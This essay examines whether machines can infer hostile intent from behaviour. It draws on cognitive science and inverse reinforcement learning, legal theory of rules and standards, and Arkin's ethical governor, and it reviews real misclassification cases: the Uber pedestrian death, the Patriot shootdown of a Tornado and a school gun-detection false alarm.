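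Baker and colleagues tested versions of their model in three experiments. Participants judged a figure's goal while it was moving, judged it in retrospect, or predicted what the figure would do next. The results supported the view that people infer goals in an approximately rational way, at least in mazes. How well each version fitted depended on the kinds of goals it allowed, such as goals that change on the way or include intermediate stops. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to social goals, such as helping or hindering another figure that is trying to get up a hill. These goals are closer to hostile intent, but inferring them is still very different from judging people at a checkpoint.

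This approach makes better use of context than a list of shapes and speeds. A wall, a puddle or a locked gate changes which routes make sense, and the prior can reflect what usually happens at that place. But the designers still have to include these features in the model. The models Baker and colleagues tested also assume that the figure knows the whole maze. A driver who doesn't slow down for a checkpoint may be attacking it, or he may not have seen the sign. To distinguish these cases, the model would also have to infer what he believes. Baker and colleagues sketched this extension but did not build it.

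### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Baker and colleagues call the reverse problem "ill-posed", meaning that the observations don't determine a single answer. The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to recover a reward function from behaviour. A reward function gives each situation or action a number for how much the person wants it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions under which a given way of behaving is the best possible. These always include the function that is zero everywhere, because someone who wants nothing does equally well whatever they do.

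That analysis assumes that people act optimally, and they don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function and a "planner". The planner is the process that turns a person's wants into actions, including its biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable choice of planner.

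Suppose a man walks up to a sentry, shakes his hand and leaves. The obvious explanation is that he wanted to be friendly and acted sensibly. He might also have wanted to hurt the sentry but always pick the action that serves his wishes least, or he might want nothing and shake hands by reflex. All three explanations fit what he did perfectly, and no amount of further observation would rule any of them out, because each also fits whatever he does next.

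Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour isn't enough to identify what that person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. To turn the friendly man into the perverse attacker, a programmer only has to reverse the signs of the reward and the planner, which adds almost nothing to the program. The program for the explanation in which he wants nothing may be even shorter than the program for the sensible one. The argument is partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a "reasonable" one. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about how people's wants relate to their actions, and that behaviour alone can't supply them.

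Nobody seriously believes in the perverse attacker. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must share assumptions of the right kind. Designers can give machines such assumptions too, so this doesn't show that only humans can read intent. Baker and colleagues had their model assume that people mostly take the most efficient route to their goal, which worked well enough in a maze, and designers can build in other assumptions. The theorem rules out a machine that learns intent from behaviour without any assumptions, which few engineers would try to build.

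The practical danger is a wrong assumption about how people choose their actions, and human observers make those too. The soldiers in Afghanistan who shot at people for running away seem to have assumed that someone with nothing to hide would stay put. Frightened people have good reason to run, and an observer who doesn't account for fear will mistake their running for a sign of hostile intent.

More varied observation can also help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch confirm that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward. But they show that, under a particular model of how people choose, an observer can recover it by watching someone pursue the same ends in sufficiently different surroundings. A benefits agency with years of records on a claimant might have such varied observations, while a guard watching a stranger cross thirty metres of open ground does not.

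### What a reaching hand gives away

Cavallo and colleagues filmed 17 people reaching for a bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a small glass. A motion capture system recorded 16 features of each movement, such as the height of the wrist, at ten points between the start of the reach and the grasp. The bottle and the table stayed the same, and the recording stopped before anybody drank or poured. Linear discriminant analysis, a statistical procedure, used only these features and assigned 92.3% of the movements to the correct intention.

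This is strong evidence against the claim that a movement never reveals what it is for. The two movements look almost the same to a casual observer, but they differ in details such as how high the wrist is two-thirds of the way to the bottle. The irreducible error for these variables is low.

People made poor use of the same information. Cavallo and colleagues showed 256 of the movements to 17 new participants, who chose the right intention 51.9% of the time, statistically no better than guessing. Other participants did somewhat better with the 100 most typical movements. When the researchers used a model of the observers' choices to select 100 movements that should be easy to read, accuracy rose to 67.7%.

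Later studies disagree about how well people can infer intent from movement. In *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* (2018), observers recognised 74% of drinking movements and 73% of pouring movements. *Observer-Agent Kinematic Similarity Facilitates Action Intention Decoding* (2020) reports that observers do better when the person they are watching moves like them. But *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* (2021) found that adults could not tell intentions apart by movement when the movements appeared in naturalistic scenes. Earlier experiments had instead mostly shown a close-up of an arm and an object from the side.

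People can also carry out the same intention in different ways. *Doing It Your Way* (2016) sorted recorded movements by similarity and found three styles of reaching for a bottle to pour, three for drinking and two for placing it in a box. A classifier that had learned from people with one style might misclassify people with another. The 92.3% result does not rule this out, because the test apparently held back one movement at a time, so the procedure would have learned from other movements by the same person.

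A bigger problem with applying these results at a checkpoint is that they concern intentions that lead to different physical actions. The hand begins to prepare for drinking or pouring before it reaches the bottle. But in Anscombe's example, the man who knows about the poison and the man who doesn't are both about to do exactly the same thing with the handle. A reach for a bottle may reveal that someone is going to pour, but not whether there is poison in the water.

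A few studies go beyond the next physical action. *Decoding social intentions in human prehensile actions* (2017) found that people reach more slowly for an object when they are going to pass it to someone. Cavallo and colleagues mention two experiments on what observers can detect. In one, observers could tell whether a person was grasping an object to cooperate or to compete. In the other, they failed to distinguish reaching for something to eat it from reaching for it to put it somewhere else. So purposes sometimes leave traces in movement, but it is hard to predict which ones will.

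The experiments also included many examples of each intention. Suppose a classifier correctly classified 92.3% of attackers and 92.3% of harmless people at the checkpoint where one person in a thousand is an attacker. Only about 1.2% of the people it flagged would be attackers. The participants in the experiments also had no reason to disguise what they were about to do.

### Nearly 13,000 variables about each family

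If sixteen variables can miss something, the obvious remedy is to collect more. Social scientists used the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition based on a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, to test how much this helps. The competition measured how much a very long list of variables reveals about events in an individual's life, though not about their intentions.

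Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave 160 teams data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each family from the child's birth to age nine. The teams also received six outcomes at age fifteen for some families and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes included the child's school grades, whether the household had been evicted and whether the main carer had lost a job.

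Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables, three about the mother and one about the child's or household's earlier situation, did almost as well. The teams used many methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than the best of them was to the actual outcomes, and most of them failed on the same families.

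The score needs some care with yes-or-no outcomes. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) notes that scores for job loss and eviction are hard to compare because 21% of carers in the training data had lost a job but only 6% of households had been evicted. The job-loss rate is close to the share of the group at the fence who were hostile, which was one-fifth. A model that predicted "no job loss" for everyone would be wrong about a fifth of the time and would miss every carer who lost a job. Salganik and colleagues found a milder version of this in the entries, which had larger errors for families that experienced the event than for the rest, where errors were small.

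To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse at school than the best model predicted. They found three reasons why children who looked the same in the data got different grades.

Some events that affected the children's outcomes happened after the last measurement. A girl called Bella had a happy childhood until her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. A boy called Charles attended an online school from the family dining room, where his parents could watch him, but he spent one term in the basement, where he played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75 out of 4, compared with a prediction of 3.15.

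Other causes existed at the time, but nobody had asked about them. When Lola was small, her mother was involved in illegal activities, and an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning. Lola averaged 3.75, well above the prediction of 3.04. Some of the survey's questions were also too coarse. At age nine, Hennessey told the interviewer that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. That answer didn't distinguish ordinary coolness from a home where her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. Hennessey averaged 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

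Each of these has a counterpart at the fence. A soldier can decide to surrender after the sensor's last reading, the system may have no record of the guardhouse's phone call, and a variable such as "long object" covers both a rifle and a rake. The interviews also suggest why adding variables may bring diminishing returns. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a few missing variables that would have greatly improved the predictions. Different factors mattered for different people, such as the neighbour for Lola and the basement for Charles.

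This is good evidence that the facts that matter can differ from one person to the next, but weaker evidence that a human would have done better. Once the grades are known, a family can nearly always offer a story that explains them, and no social worker who met Bella at nine could have foreseen her father's death. The competition also doesn't show how much of the error was irreducible. For school grades, the teams had only 2,121 children to learn from, and a list of 12,942 yes-or-no variables would allow more combinations than there have ever been people. Adding variables makes people easier to tell apart but leaves fewer examples of each kind of person, so irreducible error may fall while learning error rises.

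A different kind of variable may improve predictions more than a longer list of the same kind. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education, and did so about as well as genetic data or expert assessments, or better. An essay contains details that no survey designer thought to ask about. Lundberg and colleagues expect very short-term predictions to be an exception to the general pattern. Guessing what a man will do in the next ten seconds should be easier than guessing a child's grades in six years, because less can happen in between.

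### What does 93% accuracy at "intent" measure?

Some systems are designed to predict this kind of short-term hostile intent. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, July 2026) describes software to help a combat pilot judge an approaching aircraft. The software classifies the aircraft's intent as hostile, non-hostile or suspicious, and gets 93% of test cases right. Whether this answers the critics depends on where the test's correct answers came from.

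Bhutia and colleagues had no recordings of real combat, so they simulated 500 flights of 20 seconds for each of eight types of aircraft, from airliners to air-to-air missiles. Their software first estimates the type from variables such as speed, altitude, turn rate and radar reflection. A decision tree then estimates the intent from six variables. Three measure how strongly the estimated type belongs to each of three threat levels. The other three measure how much of the last second the aircraft met each of three geometric rules: it is getting closer, it is pointing towards the pilot's own aircraft, and, if it is behind, it is flying in roughly the same direction.

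The same rules decide whether the simulated aircraft counts as "attacking" in the first place. Bhutia and colleagues then combine this label with the type of aircraft to produce the "intent" that the decision tree has to predict:

| Type of aircraft | Attacking | Not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber, fighter or air-to-air missile | Hostile | Suspicious |
| Small drone or military helicopter | Hostile or suspicious | Non-hostile |
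| Civilian aeroplane or helicopter | Suspicious | Non-hostile |

The decision tree receives the three rules as input and has to reproduce a label that those rules helped to define. If it always knew the type of aircraft, it could in most cases look up the answer in the table. The exception is an attacking drone or military helicopter, which meets the written definitions of both "hostile" and "suspicious". The simulated pilots had no intentions, so the 93% measures only how well the tree recovers its designers' definitions when its information about the type is imperfect.

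In one of the demonstrations, the software classifies a missile as hostile while it approaches and as suspicious once it veers away, though the missile has no intentions. An enemy pilot flying over to defect might well approach head-on, and would then count as hostile.

The label may still be useful, because a pilot wants to know which aircraft are pointing at him and closing in. That behavior is close to what American rules of engagement call "hostile intent". But calling it intent encourages a commander to believe that he has learned something from the software about the person flying the other aircraft.

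Even the type of aircraft is sometimes hard to determine. In the simulation, bombers and airliners fly at the same speeds, 75 to 105 metres a second, which is far below an airliner's normal cruising speed, and turn at the same rates. The software often confused them. Bhutia and colleagues sensibly have it output "bomber or airliner" when the evidence conflicts, reasoning that an uncertain answer is safer than a wrong one. When they score whole flights, they count this answer as correct for either aircraft, even though it would not tell a pilot deciding whether to fire which of the two he was facing.

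Cavallo and colleagues avoided the circularity because they knew, independently of the wrist measurements, who was going to drink and who was going to pour. In a comparable test in the air, researchers would give crews secret orders, some to attack and others to fly past or surrender, and compare the software's output with the orders. They would also have to let the crews try to fool the software, since Bhutia and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model deception.

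## Can contextual judgement be written down as rules?

A system that never receives the guardhouse's phone call lacks a fact that a better connection might supply. Even if the system at the fence had every fact about everyone who approached, so that it could distinguish any two people and the irreducible error was zero, its designers would still have to decide beforehand which facts matter and what follows from them.

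Programmers of an automated guard might begin with the rule that anyone pointing a gun at the fence is a threat. They would then need an exception for toy guns, such as one held by a child, and more exceptions for an actor filming a scene with a replica, a hunter who has turned round to talk to a friend, and a deserter holding out his rifle to give it up. The system has the facts in each case, but nobody has written a rule that makes a film crew relevant. Critics believe that nobody could ever finish the list of exceptions. A human guard has no such list either, but he may recognise an exception when he sees one.

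### No vehicles in the park

The words of a rule have clear cases and, around them, cases the words don't settle. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in 1958, a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. It plainly covers a car, but it's unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of rules "open texture".

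Hart argued that lawmakers can't get rid of open texture because they can't foresee every combination of facts and don't fully know what they want until a case forces them to choose. Whoever banned vehicles wanted peace and quiet, but had probably never considered how much of it to give up for a child in an electric toy car. Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, doubted that even the seemingly clear cases were clear. He imagined a group of patriots who want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck fits any dictionary definition of a vehicle, but nobody can say whether the rule bans it without asking what the rule is for.

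Hart added that lawmakers could provide for everything in advance if the world had a finite number of features and they knew them all. A classifier works under similar conditions. A camera has a finite number of pixels, so the classifier can return an answer for every possible picture, but this doesn't solve the problem of unforeseen cases. A judge who sees an electric scooter for the first time can tell that nobody had scooters in mind when they wrote the rule. A classifier with only the categories "vehicle" and "not a vehicle" will put the scooter in one of them without indicating that the case is new, unless its designers have added a test for unfamiliar inputs.

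Rules can also go wrong when their wording is clear. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Frederick Schauer discussed a restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy the customers. The staff must turn away a placid old spaniel but may admit a customer with a bear. The rule is over-inclusive because it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive because it misses cases within it. A landmine is also over-inclusive, since it goes off under a cow as well as under a soldier.

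Schauer argued that these bad results are part of what makes something a rule. If the waiter may admit any dog he considers harmless, he is applying the ban's purpose and treating the ban itself as only a hint. A real rule binds him even when he can see that it gives the wrong result. Better drafting can make such results rarer, but a rule simple enough to be useful will still produce some.

### Deciding before or after the event

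Lawmakers can issue a standard instead of writing a detailed rule. In a 1992 analysis, Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by when their content is decided. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers decide what it requires before anyone drives. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what counts as excessive.

On Kaplow's account, rules cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply and to obey, since everyone has to work out what they mean each time. A rule is therefore cheaper when the same situation comes up often enough:

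number of cases > extra cost of writing the rule / saving each time someone applies it

Suppose a detailed rule about whom to admit to the base costs £45,000 more to write than the standard "admit anyone with a good reason to be here", and saves £9 of a guard's time per visitor. The rule pays for itself after 5,000 visitors. This favours using rules to check millions of benefit claims, and standards to handle rare situations that differ from one another, as many decisions to shoot do.

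The law of war relies heavily on standards, such as what a reasonable attacker would do in the circumstances. A soldier decides what such a standard requires when he sees the circumstances, but the people behind an autonomous weapon have to decide before launch, even if they do so by training a classifier. Handing the decision to the weapon therefore turns the standard into a rule in Kaplow's sense.

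Rules can be detailed. Kaplow pointed out that people often compare a simple rule with a complicated standard, then blame the rule's form for problems caused by its simplicity. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett took this idea much further. They expected lawmakers to state only a general objective, such as the best balance between road deaths and journey times. Software would predict which behaviour best serves that objective in each situation and send the person a specific instruction, called a "microdirective". A driver might receive a speed limit based on her experience, the rain and the time of day, which would give her the certainty of a rule and fit her situation as closely as a standard would.

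This is more plausible for speeding than for surrender. Crashes leave records, so software can learn which speeds cause them. If a weapon shoots a man who was lowering his rifle, nobody may find out what he was going to do, so the case can't be used to correct the software's predictions. Hart's point about aims also applies, because the software needs an exact objective. Someone has to decide how many minutes of delay to accept to save one life, or how much risk to a patrol to accept to spare a man who might be surrendering.

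### The argument that nobody can codify moral judgement

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better technology could never remove. The philosopher John Danaher sets out its core in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) and notes that further premises would extend it to weapons. With those added, the argument runs:

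1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that people can reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgement.
4. Anyone who decides to kill in war must exercise moral judgement.
5. So machines should not decide to kill in war.

Support for the second premise comes from moral philosophy. John McDowell argued in 1979, following Aristotle, that the best generalisations about how to behave "hold only for the most part". However carefully someone wrote a moral code, applying it mechanically would sometimes seem wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement depends on general principles at all, because the same fact can count for an action in one case and not in another. The fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to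 you, but not if you stole it from the library.

Danaher finds this view plausible but says he wouldn't bet his life on it. He also attacks the first premise, arguing that with machine learning, programmers don't have to write down moral principles because the machine derives its own from sample cases.

His reply shows that "codifiable" is ambiguous. McDowell's claim is about codes that people can state and apply. A learned classifier is also a code, since a computer runs it step by step, but it may consist of millions of numbers that express no principle anyone could read. To show that machines cannot judge, Purves and his co-authors need the much stronger claim that no finite procedure could match a good person's judgements. They cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that no set of separate instructions could reproduce the unspoken, intuitive knowledge that people use. That may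 have been true of the hand-written programs of his day, but it is less convincing about systems that learn patterns nobody has put into words.

Defenders of the argument can answer that people still choose a learning system's inputs and labels in advance. Suppose engineers train a weapon on recordings from checkpoints and label each person according to what the soldiers did. If those soldiers shot at people for running away, the weapon will learn to do the same. If a panel of lawyers labels the recordings instead, the weapon will learn to imitate the panel on cases like the ones it saw. But if no film crew appears in the recordings, the weapon will judge a film crew by whatever pattern it learned from other cases. And no choice of labels can make up for a missing input.

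This answer shows that learned systems inherit their makers' judgements about what matters. It doesn't show that the systems cannot judge. A recruit also learns from examples that other people chose, but unlike these systems, he can find out things that weren't in any of them.

Even if the argument succeeds, the machine wouldn't necessarily make more mistakes. Purves and his co-authors distinguish empirical mistakes (missing a relevant fact), moral mistakes (judging the facts wrongly) and practical mistakes (acting too late or too soon), and they concede that a machine might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a machine with no moral judgement that picks the wrong target 5% of the time. He sees little reason to prefer the soldier.

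Purves and colleagues answer that people who kill in war must also act for the right reasons, which a machine can't do however accurate it is. But they accept that a large enough advantage in accuracy could outweigh this, so they do not call for an absolute ban. Their argument is no longer about misjudging people and is related to the dignity objection.

### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin tried to build what these philosophers say is impossible, or at least a modest version of it. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe a prototype that sits between a robot's control software and its weapon and can block an attack. It works in five steps:

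1. The control software proposes an action, such as firing at a group of people.
2. The governor turns data from the sensors and from a military network into logical statements, such as "these are enemy forces" and "they are in a cemetery".
3. It checks the statements against stored constraints. Some are prohibitions from the laws of war and the standing rules of engagement. Others come from the orders for the mission, which may also oblige the robot to attack certain targets. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and an obligation does.
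4. If the target passes, the governor estimates the harm to civilians and compares it with the military importance of the target. It can look for a different weapon or aiming point that would do less harm.
5. It passes the permitted action to the weapon, or withholds permission.

Before the mission, a separate module shows the commander what he will be responsible for and requires him to accept it explicitly. An operator can override the governor but must identify himself, and the system keeps a record.

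One of the demonstrations is based on an event from 2006, when American forces watched a large group of Taliban at a funeral in Afghanistan and held their fire. In the simulation, an aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because the constraints protect such places. The rule works well here because a map can show where the cemeteries are.

Briggs (2012), in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, objects that systems of this kind assume somebody has already answered questions such as "is that soldier surrendering?" Even a perfect ethical reasoner would give the wrong answer if given the wrong description of the scene. In Arkin's design, the description comes from the second step, and the constraints cannot correct it. The rule "Do not shoot a soldier who is surrendering" is easy to store. Nearly all of the contextual judgement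 goes into deciding whether it applies to a man who is holding his rifle by the barrel and shouting in a language the robot may not understand.

Briggs connects this with the frame problem, the old puzzle in artificial intelligence of how a machine can tell which facts are relevant to its task. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with three robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery without inferring that the bomb, which is on the same wagon, will come too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb explodes just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They teach a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it is still outside the room, working through thousands of consequences to ignore, when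 its bomb goes off.

The same difficulty appears in a much simpler setting. Briggs gives a robot a single moral rule, that it must not knock down a tower of soda cans belonging to someone other than its operator. The robot correctly refuses an order to destroy such a tower. But when the operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight ahead, it drives into the cans, because it hasn't been given the inference that going straight would knock them down. The designers can add that inference, but they then need another for a tower hidden behind the one in front, and another for a tower that topples sideways into its neighbour. Even if they included everything, the robot might spend its time computing millions of possibilities.

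Arkin's design includes a way to respond to mistakes that nobody foresaw. When someone notices that the robot has acted wrongly, the robot raises a counter labelled "guilt" and behaves more cautiously from then on. Nobody has to know what caused the mistake, but this added caution comes only after the robot has fired.

Briggs saw no reason in principle why engineers couldn't solve these problems, though he thought a solution might be far off. Language models, which have learned much everyday knowledge from text, are more likely to correctly infer that a wagon carries whatever is on it. Schieman suggests in *LAWS and the Law* that the legal rules are harder to follow than the governor's list implies, because they are of different kinds, their words vary in meaning, and applying one can require reasoning about all the others and about similar past cases. A robot that checks constraints one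 at a time would miss much of this.

### Reasons to prefer a rule

The failures of rules are easier to document than their successes, because nobody records the prejudiced decisions that rules prevent. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that the ideal of the rule of law requires automation wherever it is possible. People are biased, tired and weak-willed, and they overreact. Programmers can write a rule without time pressure, have others check it for bias and consult the groups it will affect. The machine then applies the rule the same way under fire as it would in calm conditions.

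His example is a foreign government that wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears that its allies will use the weapons for revenge as well as victory. He suggests that autonomous weapons programmed by that government might spare more lives. Schauer made a similar point about rules in general: they take decisions away from people who might use their discretion badly, so their value depends on who would otherwise decide. The soldiers in Afghanistan who killed people for running away had discretion. A blunt rule against firing at anyone running away would have saved those people, though it would also have let some attackers escape.

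Rules that only forbid force are easier to defend than target profiles, though, because a prohibition that is too broad only stops the weapon from firing, while a target profile that is too broad can get someone killed.

Another advantage of rules is that they give people notice of how others will treat them. If both armies recognise a particular signal as surrender, a frightened soldier knows what to do to stay alive, because the rule gives him a way to surrender that the other side will understand. A learned classifier may be just as consistent, but it gives no notice if nobody can say which posture it will accept.

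MacIntosh admits that his case is strongest if law consists of clear rules that officials apply literally. If law is a continuing argument about what ambiguous rules should mean, he thinks machines could take over only parts of it, such as parking enforcement and tax returns. He adds that understanding law includes knowing that one should sometimes break it. He also believes that the "higher" functions of law and morality are easy to automate, while perception is hard. Briggs would agree about perception. But recognising a surrender involves both perception and legal judgement, because the person who sees a surrender has already made a legal judgement.

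### A pedestrian without a goal

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software did in each fraction of a second. The record shows how a fixed set of categories can keep a system from using information it has.

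The software classified every object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it used this classification to estimate the object's "probable path and intention". It assigned the object a goal based on its category, then predicted a path from that goal and the object's earlier positions. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was generally to continue along that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

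Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no set goal either. The software could still predict that one would cross the road, by extending the person's observed movement, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's category changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions and began again. The woman's category kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
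|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
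| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It planned to steer round her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. It then waited a second before braking, a delay Uber had added so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent manoeuvres. After that it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit her at 39 miles an hour. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash.

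The sensors tracked her for more than five seconds, and anyone who had plotted her positions on a map would have seen a line leading across the road. The software had those positions, but its rules made it disregard them each time it reclassified her, so missing information explains little of what happened.

Uber had foreseen that people might cross away from a crosswalk, so the pedestrian was not the kind of surprise that Hart thought no lawmaker could foresee. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally met people crossing this way and were trained for it. But the designers left the possibility out of the software's list of goals and relied on the operator's judgement to cover the gap, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and concluded that an attentive operator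 would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce the impact. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures, weak state oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, as contributing factors.

A simpler system might have done better than Uber's. The car came with Volvo's emergency braking, which responds to pedestrians and bicycles that move into the car's path, but Uber had switched it off to avoid interference between radars. When British researchers restaged the crash with a dummy, a standard car of the same model either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Braking in time requires predicting where someone is heading, but not why.

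After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road anywhere and would keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Designers can therefore repair a rule quickly once they know what it lacks, and every later pedestrian benefits. But the simulation tested the repair on the crash that had prompted it, so it does not show how many other goals the designers had left out.

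## What happened when such systems were used on people?

Uber's software never classified the pedestrian as a threat, but other systems have classified people as attackers, trespassers or cheats. Official investigators and courts have reconstructed several of these cases. In most of them, somebody knew a fact that would have prevented the mistake, but it didn't reach the people or the machine making the decision.

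### An aircraft classified as a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, reports that the Patriot battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home in on radar transmitters like the battery's own.

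The computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal from the ground. Equipment on a friendly aircraft answers this signal automatically. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

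The Patriot crew, not the computer, decided to fire. In the official summary, "operating autonomously" means that the battery was working without its usual links to headquarters. The crew saw a radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, sent a friend-or-foe identification signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms. They followed their rules of engagement. The Board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

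The system lacked information about whose aircraft it was. The Tornado's crew didn't know that their IFF equipment had stopped responding. Ground crew had tested its encrypted mode before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit might not display. There was a procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

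Battalion headquarters could also have helped the crew, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its only contact with headquarters was by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board considered that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all Coalition aircraft used. The Board counted this as a contributory factor, but the codes might not have saved the Tornado, because the Board found no firm evidence that it had replied to any IFF signal during the mission.

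The more often friendly aircraft fail to reply, the weaker a missing reply is as evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Suppose that one friendly flight in 200 has a broken IFF transponder, and that 1,000 friendly flights pass a battery for every enemy missile fired at it. The battery would then encounter five silent friendly aircraft for each missile. A precise flight profile could rule out most of those five, but a broad one would rule out fewer.

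Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. According to FlightGlobal, US Central Command described the operators as newly trained and said they fired from 25 kilometres away in "perceived self-defence". The Ministry of Defence calls them fully trained, and both descriptions may be true. Two of the later recommendations addressed the missing IFF reply by calling for a test of every aircraft's IFF after take-off and a cockpit warning that works for every type of failure.

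### A crisp packet at Kenwood High School

The Patriot crew had a minute to decide and little information. In October 2025, armed police came to a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, even though officials had the right answer within two minutes.

The school system used software from the company Omnilert, which searches camera images for guns and sends alerts to a person for review. Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, had been eating crisps outside Kenwood High School after football practice, and the software classified his crumpled packet as a gun. According to his account, reported by The Baltimore Banner, several officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found only the packet.

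Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published a timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software issues an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a safe-schools facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

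The missing fact at 7:17 was that the alert had been cancelled eleven minutes earlier. All three reviewers could have supplied it, and one of them worked with the police department that sent the officers. School administrators also received the alerts and cancellations, but only for information. According to an inspector general's report later described by The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The principal then tried to reach the safety staff and spoke to the police, and noticed the cancellation only after hearing that officers had cleared the grounds.

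The safety staff looked into the alert and dismissed it, while the principal was worried by the video, or at least not reassured by it. The software had reported an object in a picture, but by the time the alert reached the police, they were responding to a suspicious person. The camera's data contained nothing about what Allen was doing or meant to do.

The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of relying on text messages. Both recommendations concern how alerts are communicated. That focus seems right, because a better classifier might have prevented the alert but could not have helped after the reviewers cancelled it.

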